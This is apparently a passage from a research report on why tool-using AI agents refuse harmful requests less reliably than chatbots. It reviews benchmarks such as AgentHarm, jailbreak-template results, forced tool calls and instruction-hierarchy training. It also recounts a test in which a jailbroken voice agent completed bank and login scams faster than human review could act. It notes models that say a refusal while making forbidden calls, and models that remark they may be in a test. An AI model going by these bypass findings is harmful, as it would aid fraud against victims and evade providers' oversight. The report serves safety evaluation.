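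Reusing a template makes abuse easier to detect because the text repeats. A monitor that can recognize a template can check for it in each request separately, so this check could still work under Zero Data Retention. An abuser can reword the template, but some versions will fail, and finding out which ones means sending more suspicious requests. These are reasons to expect easier detection, not measurements of how often classifiers catch a known template.

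### What changes when the model has tools

Templates written for chatbots may work on agents partly because agents refuse less. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and scored their final messages and tool calls separately. All six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused the same request in words. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases.

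This result is worrying for anyone who judges an agent by what it writes, though the scoring was strict. A call to a tool that held sensitive data usually counted as forbidden, even if the model was only looking around before it refused. Models also differed widely in how often they used tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of cases, compared with 21–33% for the others, mostly because Claude usually called no tool. When they did call a tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11–24% of cases.

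Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, separated this problem from a general tendency not to refuse. They put each harmful request to five open models in three forms: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. Their main measure counts only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

Δ = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

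| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Δ with tools | Δ with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely as Llama's to disappear once the models had tools. Jailbreak-style pressure noticeably weakened refusals only in Qwen and Mistral. Having tools weakened these models' refusals more than the jailbreak-style wording did. However, the pressure in this experiment may have been milder than a template that people have refined over months. The versions with tools also named the tools in the request, so the wording changed along with the setting.

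Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the harmful tasks from AgentHarm and changed the setting from chat to agent one step at a time. Telling the model to act as an agent, with no tools present, made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models when the researchers showed the model the relevant tools but told it to reply in ordinary English, and fell further when they told it to make the tool call. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the tasks in chat and 10% at the end of this sequence. Showing the tools accounted for 35–88% of the total drop, depending on the model, or 23–62% when the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to use the tools.

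When tools were present, a classifier trained on a model's internal state in chat could still separate harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC of 0.76–0.91, so the model still represented the difference. But a request had to be more harmful before the model refused it. The refusals were also easier to break with tools than in chat. An automated search that makes small changes to the input broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's tool refusals within 40 steps, and none of its chat refusals. An attacker therefore doesn't need as strong a jailbreak against an agent.

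### Explanations particular to agents

The most common explanation is that companies collect refusal examples mostly from chat, so refusal doesn't carry over to actions. This would be mismatched generalisation applied to tools, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it directly. Rodríguez and colleagues say that their experiments cannot establish whether the gap comes from pretraining, instruction training, safety training or training in tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also reports some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. In a small trial, researchers gave open models extra training on plain written refusals only, and the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Refusals learned in text can apparently carry over to tool calls. But the researchers ran each training only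 once, and a smaller Llama model also began to make fewer harmless calls.

Another possible explanation is that a tool call has fields for the tool's name and inputs but none for the apology that usually opens a refusal. If shallow alignment is right, the missing opening should make refusals less likely, and giving an agent an explicit option to refuse should make them more likely. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested a version of this by adding refusal to the list of available actions, along with a step in which the model reasons about safety. GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to refusing more than 90%, and still completed over 90% of the harmless ones. Because the two features were added together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal option. The form of the call also can't be the whole problem, because the models that Rodríguez and colleagues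 told to reply in plain English still didn't refuse as usual.

Agents may also give more weight to finishing the task, which would make this a case of competing objectives. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that refusals fell once models could search for information, and attributed this to instructions that steer the model towards carrying out steps. But Rodríguez and colleagues tried agent-style instructions without tools and found almost no effect, so the instructions are probably not enough on their own. Refusals seem to fall because the model has something to do.

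Gupta and colleagues tried to close the gap by restoring the refusal signal inside the model to the level it had in chat. The signal was weaker when tools were present in four of their five models, and a weak signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it undid 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13–34% in the other models, mostly because the models stopped calling tools rather than making safer calls. The weakened signal is therefore one cause of the unsafe calls, but it leaves most of them unexplained in four of the five models.

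Longer tasks can also weaken refusals, because an agent may decide whether to help at the start, after which each step looks like ordinary work. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with an image, with and without tools for zooming in, reading text and running code. Every model failed to refuse more often with tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, at 13.6%, but this rose to 18.1% with them. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool calls and rose steadily with one, two and three or more calls.

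The researchers call this context dilution, where tool results bury the original request. Counting tool calls can't establish it, because a model already inclined to help will also call more tools. In a better test, they repeated the user's request and image just before the final answer, which reduced failures in every model, by 7.6% on average. Context dilution is therefore part of the cause, but apparently a small part. The content of the tool results mattered little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced about the same failure rate as the real one.

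Takehi and colleagues also found that tools changed how refusals began. Without tools, about 81% of successful refusals opened with a refusal or a safety concern, while with tools, 52% opened by describing the image. This change would be dangerous if refusal depends on the first few words, but they looked only at answers that ended in refusal, so the link to failures is a guess.

An agent that has started a task can still refuse to continue. In a case from *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), an agent gathered public background information and saved its notes, then refused when the task called for a false identity and an email with a suspicious link. A late refusal like this helps most when the harm comes at the end, as in a fraud that begins with research.

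### Who writes the instructions

Of the agent-specific explanations, the influence of the developer's instructions has the firmest support, because experimenters can change the instructions and keep everything else the same. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a short reminder to check that each action was authorised, the share of cases in which GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%. An instruction to use the tools freely instead cut it to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share varied much less, between 74% and 95%. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, safety reminders lowered Δ in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

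An honest developer can get this protection by adding a few sentences, but an abusive one will leave them out or write the opposite, and can put a template in the same place. The template is then in the part of the conversation that the model is trained to give more weight than an end user's words.

The main reply to this is the instruction hierarchy, a method of training models to follow a ranking of instructions such as OpenAI's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a narrowing set of permitted answers, starting with those that satisfy the provider's system message. Let *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> be the answers that the higher-ranked instructions still allow, and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> the answers that satisfy the next instruction down. Then

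*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if the two sets overlap, and otherwise *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub>

The model follows a lower-priority instruction only when doing so doesn't break a higher-priority one. If the provider's rules forbid impersonating a bank and the developer's instructions require it, the model should ignore the developer's instruction. But the model has to detect the conflict first, and it may fail to do so if the developer describes the fraud as a routine security call.

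Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions, such as keeping a password secret, while another model kept inventing new ways to trick it. Its average score for obeying the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Paid human attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after. When the system message contained a set of safety rules, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The drawbacks were small, though the trained model did slightly worse in comparisons of chat quality.

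The instruction hierarchy has so far done less to protect the public from abusive developers than to protect developers from their users. In the detailed results, training raised the score on conflicts between developer and user from 0.83 to 0.95, but the score on conflicts between the provider's system message and the developer stayed at 0.86. Abusive developers create this second type of conflict, the only type in that set of conversations on which training made no measurable difference. This is only one set, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

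### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. It is meant to fix the problem found in the shallow-alignment work, which is that models refuse by reflex in their opening words. Cartagena and Teixeira credit Guan and colleagues (2024) with showing that explicit safety reasoning can improve refusals.

Later results on reasoning models are mixed. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), several small reasoning models with safety training withstood 83–98% of attacks from three known automated methods. Those attacks rework the prompt for each request, so the figures don't measure resistance to a fixed template. They also don't show how many harmless requests the same models refuse. This matters because Ri and colleagues found that training methods meant to make models deliberate mainly made them refuse more in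 general. They also compared each of their four models with reasoning switched on and off. The decision to comply or refuse stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts. Where it changed, three models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth tended to refuse more of both, so none improved on both.

In the models that Ri and colleagues examined, the written reasoning often read as if the model was still deciding how to respond to a request when the outcome was already settled. About 74% of the passages in which a model seemed to change its mind came at points where repeated runs nearly always ended in the same verdict. All four were open models, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

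Agents can also reason correctly and still take the wrong action. In tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, a keyword search classified 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as cases where the model recognised the risk in its reasoning and then went ahead. The search is crude, so the proportion is approximate. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak, decided not to comply, and then requested four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user was allowed to have them. The researchers had installed controls that blocked the requests, but an abusive developer who supplies the tools has no reason to do so.

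## Controlled tests of agents with simulated tools

Experiments that change one condition at a time can explain why refusals fail, but they don't show how much of a harmful task an agent completes once it stops refusing. Andriushchenko and colleagues, mainly at the AI security company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, published the AgentHarm benchmark in October 2024 to measure this. They tested 15 models from five companies. None is a frontier model today, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons between models are still useful because every model received the same tasks and the same jailbreak template.

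### Tasks, tools and harmless twins

The researchers wrote 110 harmful tasks by hand, ten in each of 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. They based their definition of malicious on the terms of use of providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the tasks are roughly what a usage policy forbids. Each task needs two to eight tools, usually in a fixed order because the agent needs the output of one tool to call the next.

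Each task comes in four versions, which makes 440 in all. The versions differ in whether they give full details or omit some, and in whether they include a hint about which tool to call first. The researchers kept 44 for tuning, put 264 in a public test set and held back 132 as a private set. Later studies don't always use the same tasks. *When Refusals Fail*, for example, describes a public set of 176 tasks in eight categories and uses an altered refusal judge, so AgentHarm scores from different papers may not be comparable.

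The 104 tools are small programs that imitate search engines, email, a command line or a social network, and they have no effect outside the test. A search tool might return the same short list of sites whenever the query contains the right word. If an agent asks for a file that doesn't exist, most tools report this, so the agent can correct itself. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model to simulate the tools. Fixed programs are less realistic, but they give every agent the same conditions.

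Each harmful task also has a harmless version on the same topic. In one harmful task, the agent has to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. In the harmless version, it has to find a British consular office and report a lost passport by email. The harmless tasks show how well a model does this kind of work when it has no reason to refuse.

### Why AgentHarm scores completed work

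*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a later study that uses AgentHarm, explains that AgentHarm's score is designed to separate successful jailbreaks from attacks that only reduce refusals. Earlier research had found that some jailbreaks make models less capable, so a jailbroken model may agree to every request but carry it out badly. For example, an agent that agrees to order a forged passport but then emails the wrong person has done little harm.

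AgentHarm gives each run a harm score between 0 and 1, using a rubric written for that task. For the passport task, the rubric checks whether the agent called all the required tools, called them in the right order, wrote to the right address and asked for a passport in the right name. Code makes the first three checks, and GPT-4o makes the last one as a narrow pass-or-fail judgement. An agent that passes only some checks gets partial credit.

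A separate judge, also GPT-4o, decides whether the agent refused. An answer that gives a moral warning and then helps does not count as a refusal. The judge doesn't see the user's messages, which makes it harder for an attacker to mislead. If an attacker did trick it, the harm score would stay the same, and the researchers would notice the mismatch.

The two measures are linked. Let *H* be the average harm score, *r* the share of runs with a refusal, *s* the average score of runs without one, and *q* the average score of runs that contain a refusal. Then

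*H* = (1 − *r*)*s* + *rq*

If an agent always refuses before doing anything, *q* is zero. A positive *q* means the agent did part of the task in some runs that the judge counted as refusals. Anyone can work out *q* from the published values of *H*, *r* and *s*.

### One template on fifteen models

The researchers adapted a chatbot template to mention tool calls instead of written answers, and tuned it mainly on a single task from the tuning set. They put the same text before every task for every model and allowed one attempt. The table shows results for seven of the 15 models, in per cent.

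| Model | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, template | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, template | Score on unrefused tasks, template | Score on unrefused harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 72.7 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 84.2 | 89.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5 | 68.7 | 85.2 | 16.7 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7 | 56.1 | 78.4 | 3.5 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4 | 45.7 | 85.2 | 41.7 | 77.1 | 66.8 |
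| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2 | 80.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1 | 6.6 | 83.7 | 90.5 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4.3 | 4.3 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 41.5 | 38.6 |

The template affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most. Claude refused about six in seven plain requests but only one in six with the template, and when it didn't refuse, it performed as well on harmful tasks as on harmless ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored a few points lower on the harmful tasks than on the harmless versions, so the template reduced their ability only slightly. Gemini's harm score of 56.1% was lower than Claude's because Gemini was worse at the tasks, even though it refused far less often with the template.

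The template didn't lower refusals in every model. Claude 3 Haiku refused more often with it, and Llama-3.1-405B's refusal rate hardly changed. Model size doesn't explain this, since Haiku was the smallest of the Claude models and the 405B model was the largest Llama. The refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest Llama, fell from 93.9% to 33.3% with the template. Mistral Large 2 refused so rarely without the template that its refusal rate could hardly fall further.

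Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused plain requests at nearly the same rate, 83.7% and 85.2%, but under the jailbreak template Haiku refused 90.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 16.7%. A provider that tested only plain requests would have missed this difference.

A model that had seen the public tasks in training might have learned to refuse them, so the researchers also ran some of the models on the private set. The template worked about as well there, with harm scores of 68.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63.1% for GPT-4o. A run of the public test set typically cost between $1 and $4 with GPT-4o at September 2024 prices, and the researchers' main runs took around ten minutes each.

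### Forced tool calls and repeated attempts

Many providers let developers require a model to call a tool. The setting has ordinary uses, but in AgentHarm it lowered refusal rates in most models without any jailbreak text. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 48.9% to 40.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 83.7% to 63.3%. The researchers could not use the setting with the Gemini and Llama models.

The Claude 3 Opus results show why it helps to score completed work. The model's refusal rate barely moved, from 85.2% to 84.5%, but its harm score roughly doubled, from 14.4% to 29.5%. In the formula above, *q* rises from about 0.04 to about 0.20. The forced call probably carried out the first step of the task before the model could refuse, and that step earned credit under the rubric. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *q* rose from almost zero to about 0.12, probably for the same reason. Counting only refusals would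 have shown almost no change in Opus, even though with real tools the first step would already have happened.

The researchers also gave three models five attempts at each task, with some randomness in the answers, and kept the best score. With the template, GPT-4o's harm score rose from an average of 70.7% to 83.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 65.1% to 79.7% and Mistral Large 2's from 67.4% to 90.8%. The best score is a reasonable measure for an abuser who can throw away failed attempts, for example when writing phishing emails, but someone who has already phoned a victim can't start again so easily. Five attempts also give the provider five times as many suspicious requests to detect.

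### Chat compared with agents

AgentHarm includes versions of some tasks rewritten so that the model could answer in a single message without tools. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the plain requests as an agent and 72.7% in chat. With the jailbreak template, it refused 9.1% as an agent and 31.8% in chat, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 29.5% as an agent and 72.7% in chat. Claude 3 Opus refused every templated request in chat. Claude 3 Haiku was the exception, refusing more templated requests as an agent (90.9%) than in chat (72.7%).

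These percentages rest on few tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues report 76, but every percentage they give corresponds to a whole number out of 44, so the comparison probably covers 44 tasks. If so, the gap between chat and agent for plain requests was only three tasks for each of the Claude models and ten for GPT-4o. The gaps with the template are larger and harder to attribute to chance, but part of them may come from its wording, because the researchers had adapted it to tool calls and it may suit chat less well.

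The gap between chat and agents was wider in BrowserART, a 2024 test of browser agents by Kumar and colleagues. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time when the researchers asked a GPT-4o browser agent directly, without a jailbreak. When they combined several attacks, the rate was 100%, but that figure reflects an attacker who tries many methods, so it doesn't measure how often one template would work. In a study by Chiang and colleagues, also covered in the survey, a web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, though the same model on its own refused all of them.

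The gap is in the same direction in all the benchmarks, but its size varies, as expected given their different tasks and definitions of success. Later experiments in which researchers changed the setting step by step are better evidence about the cause.

### Adding an instruction to refuse

In another experiment, the researchers added a short instruction to the developer's message, telling the agent to refuse malicious or illegal requests and to give this instruction priority over whatever followed. They tested it on three models. The figures are refusal rates in per cent.

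| Model | Plain request | Plain request with instruction | Template | Template with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 82.6 | 13.6 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2 | 95.1 | 16.7 | 67.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The instruction fully offset the template's effect on GPT-4o, cutting its harm score from 72.7% to 9.5%. It cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 68.7% to 29.4%, which is still high. Mistral Large 2 followed the instruction in about a third of requests without the template and ignored it whenever the template was present.

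Telling the agent to reason before each action was less effective. It raised the refusal rate for plain requests from 48.9% to 61.7% in GPT-4o and from 85.2% to 93.2% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models refused 13.3% of requests that used the template, so the reasoning step gave no protection against it.

There are two reasons not to read too much into GPT-4o's 89.4%. The researchers had tuned the template without the instruction, and they acknowledge that someone who tuned it again might find a version that works. They also published harmless-twin scores only for the standard set-up, so it isn't clear how many harmless tasks the instruction would have made GPT-4o refuse. Other defences do have this cost. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), researchers added several defences to AgentHarm agents that rarely refused harmless tasks, and every defence raised those refusals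 substantially. To weigh the two, they combined the average score on harmless tasks, *B*, with the harm score, *H*:

*HS* = 2*B*(1 − *H*) / (*B* + 1 − *H*)

An agent scores zero if it refuses everything or completes every harmful task. With the 2024 figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score about 0.84 on plain requests and 0.45 with the jailbreak template, if *B* is its 82% on the harmless versions of the tasks.

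An abusive developer would leave the instruction out, but a provider could add its own, and the instruction hierarchy should give that one priority. Anthropic already does something similar on claude.ai, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions there strengthened the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API, where the company tested the model without them. Adding an instruction to every API request would probably annoy developers with legitimate uses, so adding one only after a flag, as Anthropic can do, seems more practical. That would help only if the classifier spots the template early enough.

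### Which explanations the results fit

The researchers tuned one template mainly on one task, and it then worked on hundreds of others. This fits the idea that a template acts on the model's tendency to refuse and that the attached request matters little. The results on the harmless versions of the tasks also fit this idea, since the template changed whether the models did the work much more than how well they did it.

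The effect of the refusal instruction supports competing objectives as the explanation for the template's success, at least in GPT-4o. With the same tools, GPT-4o refused 13.6% of the templated tasks without the instruction and 89.4% with it. The instruction would have made little difference if the model had not recognised the tasks as harmful. The template seems to have outweighed GPT-4o's tendency to refuse, but a short instruction was enough to reverse this. In Mistral Large 2, the template prevailed even with the instruction.

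Mismatched generalisation fits the gap between chat and agents better. The researchers suggest it themselves, though their experiment can't confirm it.

The results with forced tool calls partly contradict the shallow-alignment explanation. If a model's refusals depended only on how its answer opens, forcing the first call should have made Claude 3 Opus continue with the task. It still refused 84.5% of the time, sometimes apparently after doing part of the work. Forcing the first call did make several other models refuse less, but in GPT-4o the reduction was only about a quarter as large as the one from the jailbreak template.

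### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models' results are hard to compare with AgentHarm's because researchers have changed the test or built their own. Refusal rates depend on the set-up as much as on the model. GPT-4o refused about half of AgentHarm's plain requests, but in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* it refused none of the harmful tasks until the researchers added a safety step. Even without that step, its harm score was only 0.31.

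Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes with each model, have some of the most detailed recent figures on malicious requests to agents. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the company tested Claude Code, its coding agent, on 61 prompts that break its usage policy and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each one ten times. It also gave its models 112 harmful computer-use tasks, including surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

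| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 99.8% | 81.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% | 93.8% |

Anthropic ran the coding test without the extra safeguards it may use in its live service, so the figures mostly measure the model's own refusals. The refusal rates are high, and Sonnet 5's results show that a model can gain a few points by turning away legitimate work. Progress is not steady, however, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those compared and helped with permitted security work at the highest rate.

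Anthropic mentions no jailbreak template in the coding or computer-use test for Opus 5. The figures from those tests are close to the 85.2% of plain requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in 2024, before the template cut its refusal rate to 16.7%. The newer models may well resist templates much better, but the table can't show that.

An average also doesn't show whether trying again would help an abuser. Opus 5 did not refuse in 11% of malicious coding runs. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.89⁵ = 44%. If the model always accepts a few of the 61 prompts and always refuses the rest, repeating a prompt would not help. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, enough to tell roughly which is true, but it reports only the average.

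The gap between chat and agents has lasted into 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic as finding some kinds of misuse in computer-use tests that were absent or much rarer in text. Anthropic concluded that its usual training was "likely less effective in GUI settings", where the model works through on-screen windows and buttons. Its tests of Opus 4.5 gave similar results.

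*SEAM* (2026), one of two November 2026 studies of harm that the request doesn't openly ask for, gave computer-use agents tasks whose instructions did not state the hazard, along with a harmless version of each task. Open-weight and flagship models carried out the harm in 70.9–91.6% of tasks without a reasoning step and in 17.5–51.9% with one. Five proprietary models did so far less often, but three of them completed only 24.2–65.5% of the harmless versions. Without the harmless versions, GPT-6.1 Sol would have looked like the safest model in the test, because it did harm in only 0.2% of runs at its high-effort setting. *SEAM* attributes this low rate to unfinished work, since the model ran out of steps in 93% of those runs.

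The other study, *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), ran hidden programs after coding agents finished to check what they had done. The agents completed more than 89% of the tasks, and in 50.7–72.0% of cases they both completed the task and caused the harm the programs were checking for. The agents caused this harm while doing what the instructions asked, so the result is better evidence about carelessness than about resistance to an abusive customer.

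Together, these figures suggest that the best recent models refuse most openly malicious requests when they work as agents, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard. None of these 2026 tests measures how well the models resist a template that someone has refined for them.

### What simulated tools leave out

AgentHarm's simulated tools make its tasks easier than real ones. When a search tool returns the right site every time, the agent doesn't run into dead ends, blocked pages or people who don't reply. A harm score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that an agent would succeed at 70% of real frauds, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe their tasks as proxies for harm. The rubrics can also understate an agent's ability by giving it a lower score when it reaches the goal in an unexpected way.

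Simulation may also affect refusals, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently with a real customer. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remarked more often than Anthropic's other recent models that they might be in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the behavior of such models outside a test is harder to predict.

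All of AgentHarm's requests are in English and openly malicious. A real abuser has reason to describe a fraud as routine customer service, and SEAM's results suggest that this would help, because the little harm that remained in one of the stronger models disappeared when the researchers stated the hazard. The user in AgentHarm also sends only one opening message, whereas a real abuser could reword a refused request or split it into smaller ones. In these respects, AgentHarm probably understates what an abuser could get.

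AgentHarm doesn't test monitoring or bans. The researchers ran the private tasks on their own deployment of the models in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which did not share the inputs with the models' developers. This kept the tasks out of future training data, but it also meant the developers' classifiers and reviewers could not check them. The researchers measured what the agent did and whether it refused, and did not try to learn whether a provider would have flagged the account.

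## A controlled test on live websites with OpenAI's Realtime API

In October 2024, the month AgentHarm appeared, three computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested a jailbroken agent on real websites, including Gmail and Bank of America, instead of simulated tools. They used OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice agents that had launched on October 1 with a published list of safeguards. Readers can therefore compare those stated safeguards with what an agent managed to do soon afterwards.

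### The safeguards at launch

The Realtime API lets a developer's software keep a connection open to a model, exchange speech with it directly and have it call tools during the conversation. OpenAI released the API as a public beta for all paying developers. It had also worked with Twilio, which connects software to the phone network, so that developers could put their agents on phone calls.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) lists the protections. Automated systems would monitor the service, and people would review flagged inputs and outputs. The usage policy banned spam and deception, and developers had to make clear to users that they were talking to an AI unless this was obvious. The API used the same version of GPT-4o as ChatGPT's voice mode, which OpenAI had already evaluated. OpenAI had also asked its network of outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its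 weaknesses, to test the API. They found that it "didn't introduce any high-risk gaps not covered by our existing mitigations".

The strength of that last statement depends on which risks OpenAI counted as covered. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists some of the risks the company had evaluated, such as the model identifying a speaker, generating a voice without authorisation or producing disallowed content. Most of these risks concern what the model says, but in a phone scam it may say nothing worse than a polite request for account details. If OpenAI relied on monitoring and review to deal with scams, its statement could be true even if an agent could complete one, because the company would expect to catch the customer responsible afterwards. OpenAI did not mention any way to end a call in progress.

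### How the researchers tested the agents

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) started from seven common scams listed by the Texas attorney general's office. They tested five and left out two that needed fewer steps than scams already in the test. Their claim that the agents can perform all seven is therefore partly an inference, though a reasonable one.

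Each agent consisted of GPT-4o, five tools for operating a web browser and instructions for one scam. The instructions averaged 232 tokens. The program was 1,051 lines long, and most of those lines handled the voice connection.

GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle users' credentials, such as passwords. The researchers got past this with "a standard jailbreaking prompt template". They don't say which template they used, how often the model refused without it, or how many templates they tried. The word "standard" suggests they didn't write it themselves.

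The refusal the researchers describe is also narrower than a refusal to commit fraud, since a model might decline to take a password from an honest customer for privacy reasons. They don't say whether GPT-4o ever objected to the deception. At least one of the five scams, in which the agent poses as a tax official and asks for gift cards, may not have needed the victim's password.

In each test, a researcher talked to the agent and played a credulous victim who gave it what it asked for. The researchers ran each scam five times and counted a success only after checking by hand that the intended result had happened on the real site. For the bank scam, they confirmed that the money had moved. This standard is stricter than AgentHarm's, which gives partial credit.

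### Nine successes in 25 runs

The table gives the results. The researchers calculated the number of tool calls, the time and the cost from successful runs only. The intervals were calculated for this report from the number of successes.

| Scam | Site | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate | Tool calls | Time | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing an email login | Gmail | 3 of 5 | 23–88% | 5 | 112 s | $0.28 |
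| Stealing a social media login | Instagram | 2 of 5 | 12–77% | 4 | 77 s | $0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | MyMonero | 2 of 5 | 12–77% | 16 | 122 s | $0.12 |
| Bank transfer | Bank of America | 1 of 5 | 4–62% | 26 | 183 s | $2.51 |
| Gift cards for a false tax official | Google Play | 1 of 5 | 4–62% | 13 | 86 s | $0.17 |

The overall success rate was 36%, or nine runs out of 25. With so few runs, chance could have moved this figure a long way. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the data:

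( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.36 and *n* = 25, the interval is about 20% to 55%. It applies only to this mix of scams and this cooperative victim, because the formula accounts only for random variation between runs.

The differences between scams are even less certain. The agent stole the Gmail login three times and completed the bank transfer once. If the two scams were equally hard and the agent succeeded four times in the ten runs, a split at least this uneven would happen about half the time, so the success rates alone can't show that the bank scam was harder. It probably was, since it took five times as many tool calls and the researchers saw errors as the agent worked through the bank's complicated site.

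For each of the two scams with a 20% success rate, the time and cost figures come from a single run. Fang and colleagues put the average cost of a successful scam at under $0.75, and the five costs in the table average about $0.65. These averages leave out failed runs, which an abuser would also pay for. If a failed run cost as much as a successful one, the 25 runs cost about $16.35, or $1.82 for each success. That would still not deter anyone who expects to steal hundreds of dollars.

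In many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors. In the Gmail scam, for instance, the agent mistranscribed a username or password but did everything else correctly. The researchers don't attribute any failure to a refusal, so the template seems to have worked well enough that the main limits were transcription and web navigation.

### Three minutes against a review queue

In the successful bank transfer, the agent made 26 tool calls in 183 seconds and retried five actions that had failed. The money moved only at the end, after the victim had given away a password, so a check that stopped the session earlier would have prevented the transfer but not necessarily the loss of the password.

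Human review of flagged content could hardly have stopped such a call, because a reviewer would have had to receive the flag, read or listen to the conversation and act on it within three minutes. Review can still protect later victims, but it protects fewer of them the more calls the abuser makes first. At launch, OpenAI limited its highest tier of customers to about 100 simultaneous sessions. A developer at that limit could have run nearly 2,000 calls of this length in an hour, assuming that enough people answered. OpenAI removed the limit on simultaneous sessions in February 2025, though other rate limits remain.

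A fast automated check would have had plenty of evidence. The browser ran under the researchers' control, but the agent had to send the code of each web page back to the model to read it, and this text accounted for most of the $2.51 cost. OpenAI's servers therefore received the agent's claim to be calling from the bank, its request for a password and the contents of the bank's own pages. A real bank has no need to log in through its public website with a customer's password. A classifier that looked at the speech and tool calls together could probably have recognised the fraud, while one that looked only for harmful language might have mistaken the call for customer service.

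The researchers don't report whether OpenAI's monitoring flagged any of the calls or whether the company later took action against their account. Nine calls ran to completion, so no safeguard stopped them in time. The study supports no other conclusion about the monitoring, and 25 calls from one account might have been too few to form a detectable pattern.

### What the study leaves out

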